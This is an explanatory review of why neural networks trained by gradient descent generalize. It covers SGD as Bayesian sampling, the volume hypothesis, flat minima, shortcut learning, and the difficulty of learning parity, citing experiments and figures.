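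In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether SGD does so too. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones on 10,000 MNIST images, stopping after the first epoch with 100% training accuracy. They defined a network's function by its labels for 100 test images, which allows about 1.3 × 10³⁰ functions. They repeated the training a million times and counted how often each function appeared. Drawing random networks until one fit all 10,000 images was infeasible, so they estimated the Bayesian probabilities with a Gaussian process. This matches a randomly drawn network exactly only if the network is infinitely wide.

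For the most frequent functions, the SGD and Bayesian probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian estimate. The team found similar agreement with several variants of SGD, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a network that classified film reviews. They concluded that the parameter-function map is the primary source of the preference and the optimizer a secondary one.

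The agreement is less impressive than it might seem with about 10³⁰ possible functions, because both methods label about 98 of the 100 test images correctly and only 5,051 functions make two errors or fewer. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the error rates on single images roughly determine how probable each function is. SGD and the Bayesian estimate therefore agree mainly about which images are hard, and they might differ more on a harder task. Still, the Bayesian estimate was slightly more accurate than SGD, which is good evidence that very wide networks can generalize on this task without gradient descent.

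*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) uses similar language for a narrower claim. It analyses SGD with a constant learning rate, which ends up moving around a single minimum. With the right settings, the points SGD visits resemble Bayesian samples from that neighbourhood, but this doesn't explain why training reached that minimum rather than another. SGD could sample the whole loss landscape this way only if its gradient noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions, according to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017). Real networks don't generally meet this condition.

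### The volume hypothesis

The volume of a set of solutions is the amount of weight space it fills. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalize well fill far more of the region with low training loss than solutions that generalize badly do. Almost any method that fits the data would then be likely to find one that generalizes well.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the hypothesis is instead that volume is the main influence, apart from the loss, on which networks gradient descent produces. Both versions could be wrong if networks that generalize only moderately well fill most of the volume, but gradient descent finds ones that generalize better.

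In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and others tested the hypothesis by training networks through guesswork, a method they called guess-and-check. The number of guesses needed quickly becomes impractical as labels are added. Coin tosses match 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. Chiang's group found that guessed and SGD-trained networks had similar test accuracy when their losses were similar, after adjusting for the size of the weights. The group concluded that the bias of SGD was secondary.

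Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to SGD's initial weights. They produced 2,000 small image networks by guess-and-check and 2,000 by SGD, all of which fit the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the initial weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang's experiments, average test accuracy was 82.8% for guess-and-check and 83.6% for SGD. With a standard, smaller initial scale, SGD reached 96.3%.

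Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the labels are right, and SGD practically stops. Guess-and-check isn't affected by the scale, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these ReLU networks by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the labels. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, and test accuracy improved in almost every case.

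In this experiment, most of the parameter volume that fitted the training images generalized worse than the solutions SGD reached. But the network's own preference still accounted for much of the improvement over chance. Choosing at random among all possible labellings that fit the 16 images would give 50% test accuracy. The parameter-function map raised this to about 83%, and SGD raised it further to 96%.

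As Peleg and Hein made their networks wider, those trained with SGD became more accurate, but those found by guess-and-check stayed about the same, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Adding layers made the guess-and-check networks less accurate, and those trained with SGD either got worse too or stayed about the same, so Peleg and Hein attributed the harm to the architecture. They don't claim that depth hurts with larger training sets.

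*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis can fail for matrix factorization, a family of models that includes the deep linear networks in which gradient descent learns one pattern at a time. When the width is large compared with the depth, most of the weight settings that fit the training data don't generalize well, and gradient descent is necessary to find ones that do.

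Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, reached the opposite result with methods that physicists use to simulate molecules. They estimated how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the test performance with the largest volume was often at least as good as well-tuned SGD's. The published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that the advantage is more pronounced in narrower networks.

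### Counting the networks that fit

Pakman and colleagues suggested that the amount of data explains the conflict, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and Yang's group used more. They tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Their base model has 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. They wanted to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Random draws would practically never fit the larger training sets, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which works as follows:

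1. Start at some setting of the weights, with the estimate of g equal to 1 for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually three to nine, and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. If the new pair's estimate is 100 times as large as the old one's, for example, the change has a 1% chance.
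4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
5. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and repeat, until f is almost exactly 1.

Pairs with many settings get more visits at first, but each visit raises that pair's estimate and makes another visit less likely. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true counts.

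To make this feasible, the team considered only settings that got at most five training examples wrong, and used several walks to cover different ranges of accuracy. The longest run still took 645 hours. Among settings with a perfect training score, the count peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so a randomly sampled setting would almost always have about that accuracy. The table compares this peak with gradient descent for the base model. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

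| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

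Across three architectures and both data sets, the gap fell from 21–30 points with 30 images to 5–14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as the training set grows.

However, the gap never closed, and a gap in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. When measured by the ratio of error rates, gradient descent's advantage grew between 30 and 600 images in all three architectures on MNIST and shrank in all three on Fashion-MNIST. When the team trained the base model on MNIST with small batches instead of the whole training set at each step, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4 instead of growing. Gradient descent also needed much less data. In all six combinations of architecture and data set, it was more accurate with 300 images than random sampling was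 with 600.

The width of the network may matter as well as the amount of data. Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the examples Yang and colleagues studied, high-volume solutions lost their advantage once the network was wide enough. In Pakman's experiments, doubling the width of one layer slightly raised the accuracy of random sampling in five of six comparisons, whereas Peleg and Hein had found almost no effect. Pakman's team suspects this difference comes from the particular networks or data sets.

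These experiments are also far from ordinary training. Pakman's networks have binary weights, and the "gradient descent" is Adam combined with a method for training such weights. The team says it was isolating geometric effects, not modelling large-scale training. The results support a substantial role for the network's own bias, but they don't show that the optimizer's role would disappear with more data.

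Pakman and colleagues also object to volume as a fundamental explanation. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the test data, so solutions in the same region of weight space can generalize well on one task and badly on another. A bias towards simple functions, by contrast, is a property of the network and the distribution of its weights. When the true function is simple, this bias makes good solutions fill a large volume.

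### Flat minima

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if it rises quickly. Near a minimum, moving a distance d in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λd², so the loss stays within ε of its minimum value as long as d is below about √(2ε/λ). If the curvature is 100 times lower, the weights can move ten times as far. If this is true in ten independent directions, the low-loss region has 10¹⁰ times the volume. Networks have thousands or millions of directions, so small differences in curvature can produce very large differences in volume.

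Valle Pérez and colleagues cite an experiment by Lei Wu and others that produced networks with test errors from a few percent to nearly 100%. The flatter minima generalized better. The volume hypothesis would predict this result, but the result doesn't explain why good solutions are flatter. Valle Pérez's group suggests that the good solutions compute simpler functions, which more settings of the weights can produce.

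One objection to explaining generalization by flatness is that flatness can change without changing the function. Suppose a network computes a × b × x and has to output 1 when x = 1. With the squared-error loss ½(ab − 1)², the total curvature at a solution is a² + b². This is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), but both solutions give the same output for every input. Laurent Dinh and others made this objection in 2017, and ReLU networks allow the same kind of rescaling between layers. Curvature alone therefore can't determine how well a solution generalizes, although a measure that accounts for rescaling might still be informative.

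Flatter minima don't always predict better, either. Glowacki (2026, *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*) trained networks to distinguish two kinds of particle jets, with and without a penalty that encouraged them to respect a physical symmetry. The penalty reduced the total curvature to about an eighth, but accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed (94.0% with the penalty, 94.2% without). The flatter network did better on jets from particles absent from training. On the hardest such test, its ranking score was 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the other network and 0.5 for guessing. But the penalty could have caused both the flatness and the improvement, and Glowacki measured the curvature of only one network of each kind.

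Either the network or gradient descent could explain why training ends at a flat minimum, so that result alone can't show which is responsible. Flat regions of the network's loss landscape are larger, so a random search is more likely to land in them. But gradient descent with a large learning rate also can't stay at a sharp minimum, however it got there.

The amount of data also matters. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) applies the volume hypothesis to small training sets, which implies that training finds the minima with the largest volume for those few examples. A network that fits 60,000 images also fits any 600 of them, so the better solution still exists when training uses only the 600. If the hypothesis is right, training usually misses that solution because worse ones fill more of the space.

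## When does training settle for an easy feature although a better one exists?

A feature is any property of an input that helps to predict its label. In Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, the label is "waterbird" or "landbird". Most of the waterbirds appear in front of water and most of the landbirds in front of land, so a network can get most training images right by recognizing either the birds or the backgrounds. If it uses the backgrounds, it will mislabel a duck standing in a forest. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under other conditions. Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained networks to rely on such features, and it is most puzzling when the training data also contain a better feature that the network could have learned.

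### Simple features against better ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was. Each input was a list of numbers, usually 50. One number, the linear feature, was positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separated the classes. Along each complex feature, the classes alternated in five or seven bands, so separating them took four or six cuts.

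To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples so that they no longer matched the labels. When all the features predicted the label perfectly, shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features together left it unchanged. This held even with 249 complex features and one linear feature.

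The team then added noise to the linear feature so that it predicted at most 95% of the labels. The other features, which had seven bands each, still predicted all of them. Networks with one or two hidden layers nevertheless relied on the linear feature alone and scored 94–95% on test data of the same kind. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help. When the researchers removed the linear feature, the same networks learned the seven-band features from the same number of examples and scored 100%. The networks could therefore represent the better solution, and training could reach it, but only when the easier feature was absent.

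The same thing happened with images that showed a handwritten zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle had no effect on their outputs. One of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Researchers in this field often use such designed data because there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, as *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out. For example, nobody can count the cuts that a wing shape in a photograph requires.

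### Predictivity and availability

A network might use a feature because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these properties predictivity and availability, and varies them separately. Each input combines two hidden numbers, a core feature that matches the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matches it no more often than that. The shortcut is made more available by multiplying it by a larger factor before adding it to the input.

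When two noisy features are correlated, even the statistically optimal classifier gives some weight to both. Hermann's team therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. Networks favoured the more available feature when both were equally predictive. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. For example, a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature produced a clear bias, which grew with added layers. Linear models were close to optimal, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to create a bias.

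For very wide two-layer ReLU networks, the team derived a rule for how a feature's amplification, a, trades off against its predictive strength, μ. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a × μ. A feature that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, so the network is more sensitive to the weaker feature once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The proof relies on approximations, and the two sensitivities first differ in a ninth derivative, so the result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

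In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was the less predictive of the two. On Waterbirds, the network was much more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds whose background didn't match their type.

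A feature's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate outside a designed data set. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability in trained models and found that it rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label.

### Gradient starvation

An easy feature can also slow the learning of a harder one. With the logistic loss, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵘ), where u is again the label times the model's output. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when u is 0. Once an easy feature has raised u to 5, the factor is 0.0067, so the same example contributes 75 times less to learning a harder feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a case where common features held back the learning of rarer ones.

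Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) made the idea precise in *Gradient Starvation* by defining one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength in a very wide network with a nearly fixed kernel. They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

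Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the square of the network's outputs. This keeps u from growing, so every example still contributes some gradient. On celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy on the rarest group, blond men, rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, doubt that starvation is the right explanation. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always equalled the label. Another matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. After 50,000 epochs, the model was 100% accurate on the training data but less than 40% accurate on test data in which the large input matched the label only 10% of the time. Spectral decoupling fixed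 the problem even though one of the assumptions behind the starvation theory does not hold for this task.

Puli's team instead blames gradient descent's preference for the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Because the shortcut is ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. The shortcut is wrong for about 100 training examples, but the model can fit those using their random noise, much as a network memorizes random labels. The paper proves that, with a large enough shortcut and enough noise inputs, a solution that combines the shortcut with noise has a shorter weight vector than any solution that relies mainly on the perfect feature.

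The two explanations make different predictions about longer training. If the only problem were that the harder feature received too little gradient, more training could eventually make up for it, but if the maximum-margin solution itself depends on the shortcut, more training only brings the model closer to that solution. The margin explanation also accounts for why a linear model failed here but did well in Hermann's experiments. Hermann's inputs contained only the two features, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorize the exceptions.

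### When a complex feature pays for itself

The amount of data matters as well, and an argument about compression predicts how. Suppose someone wants to send a list of labels to a person who already has the inputs. They can send a prediction rule, followed by whatever corrections it needs:

total bits = bits to describe the rule + bits to correct its predictions

A simple rule takes few bits to describe but needs corrections for every new batch of examples. If colour matches the label 75% of the time and a digit's shape always determines it, the colour rule needs an average of 0.81 bits of corrections per label, while the shape rule needs none. If the shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe, it needs fewer bits in total than the colour rule and its corrections after about 2,470 examples (2,000 / 0.81).

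Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks switch features where this calculation predicts. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. To estimate a feature's description length, the researchers made it the only useful feature and trained networks on more and more examples. They measured the error at each stage on examples the network had not yet seen, then added up the amounts by which these errors exceeded the final error. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

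In one experiment, shape always gave the right answer and colour was right 75% of the time. Networks trained on small samples relied on colour, and those trained on larger ones relied on shape. In a second experiment, shape was right 85% of the time. Colour was useless by itself because half the images used one colour code and half used the reverse, but a strip of pixels at the edge carried one of 100 patterns, which revealed which code applied. Networks relied on shape at intermediate sample sizes and on the patterns at larger ones. More data thus led networks away from the shortcut in the first experiment, but in the second it led them to a rule that would fail on images with new patterns.

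Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually rather than at a single sample size. This is good evidence that the trade-off is real, at least for the small fully connected networks in the study. But the researchers measured simplicity by training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The theory therefore predicts which feature a network will rely on from how quickly it learns each one alone, and does not explain why colour is quicker to learn than shape.

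Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a similar trade-off for Bayesian learning. With n examples and an average loss of L per example, a solution's fit contributes a factor of e⁻ⁿᴸ to its probability. The volume of surrounding weights that fit about equally well contributes a second factor, which shrinks roughly as n^(−λ). The number λ measures effective complexity. In an ordinary statistical model it is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much lower, because many changes to the weights leave the function the same. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

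F = n·L + λ·log n

The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose an easy solution has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 5, while a better one has zero loss and a λ of 50.

| Examples | Free energy of the easy solution | Free energy of the better solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 146 | 461 |
| 48,600 | 540 | 540 |
| 100,000 | 1,058 | 576 |

The better solution becomes more probable than the easy one near 48,600 examples, where 0.01n equals 45 log n. With only 1,000 more examples, it is nearly 9,000 times as probable.

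SGD doesn't have to follow this rule. A Bayesian learner weighs all the settings of the weights at once, while SGD takes a single path and can stop at the easy solution even after the better one has become more probable. The formula also has no term for the optimizer. In the routing task described earlier, ordinary and spectral gradient descent reached different solutions with the same network and data, so free energy alone can't have determined which solution training reached.

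### Where a weaker simplicity bias helps

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for tasks on which standard networks are too biased towards simple functions. They changed the bias through the activation function, the curve that each hidden unit applies to its input. Instead of ReLU, they used a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve performance on held-out data. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output went up and down along straight lines between training examples.

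On four standard image classification tasks, the learned curves hardly improved on ReLU. A search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a widely used smooth variant. But when the networks had to output the class as a single number, as in regression, the learned curves gave clearly better accuracy than ReLU on the same images. The more accurate regression networks also computed more complex functions.

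Learned curves also helped on 16 tabular datasets, a kind of data on which ReLU networks usually do worse than decision trees. In a table, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and a bias towards smooth functions makes such jumps hard to learn. Networks with learned curves matched the trees. But the best level of complexity varied, and on some tables simple functions were best and ReLU did quite well.

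The gains were largest on algorithmic tasks. For addition modulo 27, where the sum starts again from 0 after 26, networks with a learned curve converged about ten times as fast, which nearly removed the long delay before generalization known as grokking. The team also trained one curve on 22 such tasks together and scored accuracy or speed relative to the best result on each task. The shared curve averaged 61.5%, versus 19.9% for ReLU.

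To study shortcuts, the team trained networks on images that combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, both of which predicted the label. The ReLU network used only the digit, the simpler feature, and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With a different activation function, the network relied more on the photograph at first, but with enough further training it came to rely mainly on the digit.

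The comparison somewhat favours the learned curves, because the researchers fitted them to each task and used a standard ReLU as the baseline. But the same search produced almost no gain in image classification, so the extra tuning alone is unlikely to explain the gains elsewhere. A related problem affects time series forecasting models. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) found that models that read 16 values at a time are biased towards slow variations over fast ones, which can hurt their forecasts of chaotic systems.

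### Is the data set to blame?

People often argue that a network that learns a shortcut has drawn the correct inference from its data, so the fault lies with whoever collected the data. This is right in some well-known cases. Pezeshki and colleagues also tested spectral decoupling on coloured digits, where it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. But colour matched 80–90% of the training labels and shape could match only 75%, so a good statistician with no other information would also have relied on colour.

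When two features predict the label equally well, as in Shah's digit-and-vehicle images, the data give no reason to prefer either, so using the digit isn't a mistake. Shah's noisy linear feature is harder to defend this way, because the network lost accuracy even on test data of the same kind. The compression argument can still justify the network's choice. The noise left the label undecided for 10% of the examples, and specifying each of those labels takes one bit, or 0.1 bits per example overall. If a complex feature took 2,000 bits to describe, using it would shorten the total description only after about 20,000 examples, even if a network could learn it from far fewer when it was the only feature available. Marty and colleagues likewise call memorization the rational solution when data are very scarce.

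Hermann and colleagues compared networks with the optimal classifier for the same data and found that nonlinear networks relied too much on the shortcut feature. Linear models trained on those data came close to the optimum, so the data contained enough information to learn how much to rely on each feature.

Puli and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the loss. Under any sensible theory of inference, their 1,000 examples favour the perfect feature. It takes about eight bits to pick out one input from 300, whereas correcting the shortcut's errors would take about 470. The model still relied on the shortcut when trained with the standard loss. When trained with four losses that discourage large margins, and so push all the examples towards the same margin, it relied on the perfect feature and generalized far better.

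The new losses also helped on real data. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. The researchers chose the training settings without using information about the groups. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

| Data set | Shortcut | Standard loss | Four alternative losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | Gender | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
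| Waterbirds | Background | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| Toxic online comments | Mentions of identity groups | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Better data collection would not always remove the problem either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) reports that a bias towards simplicity can do harm even when the groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, because some groups are harder for the model to learn than others.

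Changing the loss to push all examples towards the same margin introduces its own assumption, though. Equal margins make sense when a single feature determines the label, as a bird's body does in Waterbirds. When every feature is noisy, the best predictor should be more confident about some examples than others, which this loss discourages.

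## Can a network represent a solution that training does not find?

The networks that Shah and colleagues trained learned a complex feature once the easier one was gone. Some functions are hard to learn even when no easier feature is available. The standard example is parity, where each input is a string of n bits and the label is 1 if an unknown set of k of those bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

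A very small network represents this function exactly. For k = 3, let c be the number of ones among the three relevant bits. Three ReLU units are enough:

output = ReLU(c) − 2·ReLU(c − 1) + 2·ReLU(c − 2)

This gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for c = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each unit has a weight of 1 on the relevant bits and 0 on the rest, so the hard part is finding the relevant bits. With n = 50, there are 19,600 possible sets of relevant bits for k = 3 and 15,890,700 for k = 6.

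A small amount of data is enough to identify the right set. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 40 examples almost certainly leave only one of the 15.9 million. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, also finds the set quickly, but gradient descent has much more trouble.

### A weak signal in the gradient

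Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3, and a network computes the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4. It has two of the three bits right, but its output matches the label only when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time. The parity of three wrong bits also matches the label half the time. The accuracy of a wrong set of bits therefore does not show which of them are right, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*.

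The gradient has almost the same problem. With squared error, the labels affect it only through averages of the label multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. Parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so no derivative can correlate strongly with many of them. Kim and Suzuki (2024) quantify this with a bound in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. If N sets are equally likely to be the right one, the part of the gradient that depends on the right set has an average squared size proportional to at most 1/N. Its typical size therefore shrinks as 1/√N, which is 1/140 for k = 3 and about 1/4,000 for k = 6. When k grows in proportion to n, this part becomes exponentially small, and equally small worst-case errors in the gradient can make any method that takes only a polynomial number of steps fail.

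For small k, the faint signal can be enough for training to find the solution. Barak and colleagues analysed a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1 and found that the average gradient is larger in magnitude for the relevant weights than for the irrelevant ones. With five bits, two of them relevant, their formula gives 0.1875 for each relevant weight and 0.0625 for each of the others. The gap shrinks as n increases, and the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1). For n = 50, that is on the order of 125,000 examples for k = 4 and 312 million for k = 6.

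### Progress before the loss falls

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities of k bits out of n, with k from two to four and n at most 30, using fresh random examples at each step. For every combination of settings, there was at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs solved the task within 100,000 steps. The number of steps needed grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, and grew faster than that on larger problems. In most of the networks, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly to 100%.

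Training does not seem to be a random search that eventually gets lucky, because such a search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did. Runs that started from the same weights also took about the same time when they used different examples. The weights moved steadily away from their starting values during the plateau, long before the loss changed. For a simplified network, the team proved that when n is large and k is at least 3, training spends nearly all its time with an error above 49%.

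A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that training can't reach a solution. During the plateau, the networks in these runs did no better than guessing, although they had already made substantial progress toward the right answer.

### How many inputs at once

If we write the bits as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, the parity of four bits is just their product, z₁z₂z₃z₄. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare it with a "staircase" function of the same four inputs:

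z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

The staircase contains the same product, but it is much easier to learn. Its first term gives a strong gradient for z₁. Once the network responds to z₁, the second term gives a strong gradient for z₂, and so on. To learn the product alone, the network has to find all four inputs at once.

The leap of a function is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the product a leap of 4. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that with d inputs, SGD on fresh examples takes about d^(L−1) steps to learn a function of leap L, or about d steps if L is 1. With d = 100, that is on the order of 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the product. Adding a term to a hard function can therefore make it reachable by training. The product of six inputs has a leap of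 6, but adding the product of the first three lowers the leap to 3, which cuts the estimate from ten billion steps to 10,000.

In one experiment with 100 input variables, the target was the sum of z₁ and three products, those of the first 5, first 9 and first 14 variables. The loss fell in four stages separated by plateaus, as the conjecture predicts. The proof covers only two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and layers trained one after the other. It also assumes that SGD never uses an example twice. The researchers expect reusing examples to reduce the number needed.

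### Transformers and sensitive functions

If every bit is relevant, there is only one possible set, so there is nothing to search for. Transformers still have trouble learning parity in this case, and Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain why in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They measure a function's sensitivity by the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own, averaged over all inputs. This is 1 for a function that returns the first bit, about √n for a majority vote and n for the parity of all n bits.

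An attention head averages over the positions in a string, so in a long string one bit changes the average very little. Parity depends on every bit, so a network that computes it has to magnify these small differences. Layer normalization can do this, because it divides the signals by their standard deviation, which can be tiny. But it also magnifies the effects of small changes in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for a wide enough transformer that computes parity, even minute random changes to the weights cause large errors once the input is long enough. Solutions that compute parity therefore lie in narrow, isolated regions of parameter space, surrounded by settings that compute much less sensitive functions.

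Their experiments fit this account. In transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the minima for parity became steadily sharper as the strings got longer, while those for less sensitive functions stayed orders of magnitude flatter. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss dropped to zero just as sharpness rose steeply. The researchers also trained transformers on part of the truth table for random ten-bit functions. The networks completed the tables with functions that were less sensitive than the true ones and had flatter minima. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work that links low sensitivity to flatter minima for other kinds of input too.

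The theorem describes where the solutions are in the limit of very long inputs, but it doesn't describe how training proceeds. It also covers transformer encoders, whereas most language models are decoders, in which each position can attend only to earlier ones. Gradient descent alone can't explain the difficulty, since recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, easily learn parity and apply it to strings longer than those they were trained on.

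### Making parity reachable

Kim and Suzuki made parity learnable by training a transformer on intermediate answers. Their model computes the parity of two bits at a time, then combines the results in pairs until one is left. For 32 relevant bits out of 64, this takes 31 steps. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 bits from 64, but at most 4,371 possible pairs at each step.

Researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 100,000 examples. When the loss covered only the final answer, the model got stuck almost immediately and gave nearly the same output for every input. Adding layers didn't help. The model learned the task when the loss also covered the intermediate answers and the model received the correct earlier answers during training. In theory, a single gradient step is enough in this setup. When the model had to build on its own earlier answers instead, errors accumulated and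 it failed, even with the intermediate labels. It succeeded after the researchers added a filter that blocked each level of the calculation until the level below it worked.

All these models could represent the chain of steps, so the difference came from training. But this setup provides a lot of help. The model contains a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their parity, and supplying the intermediate answers requires already knowing which bits are relevant.

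Hahn and Rofin's theory also predicts that intermediate steps help. If a transformer writes down the running parity after each bit, each new answer depends on only the previous answer and one more bit. The sensitivity of each step therefore stays constant as the string gets longer, and in their experiments the minima stayed fairly flat even for about 300 bits. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive a bound on the generalization error for parity that grows exponentially with the length of the string if the model answers in one pass, but only linearly if it works step by step. The bound assumes a learner that finds flat solutions with small weights. It is only an upper limit, so its exponential growth doesn't prove that learning to answer in one pass must fail.

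Recent work has tried to give the model less help. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) uses a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks of increasing difficulty. At first only one bit varies and the others are fixed at +1, so the label depends on that bit alone. Each later phase lets one more bit vary, and the model can combine it with an internal result learned in the previous phase. The method uses no labels for these internal results, and it did substantially better than a curriculum that changed only the data. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) starts with the whole chain of written steps and shortens it phase by phase, aiming for a model that gives the parity directly.

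Revealing part of the answer is another option. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), the task is a long chain of three-bit parities. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, fails because the model almost never produces a correct chain by chance. Revealing one bit turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one, which takes far fewer examples to learn.

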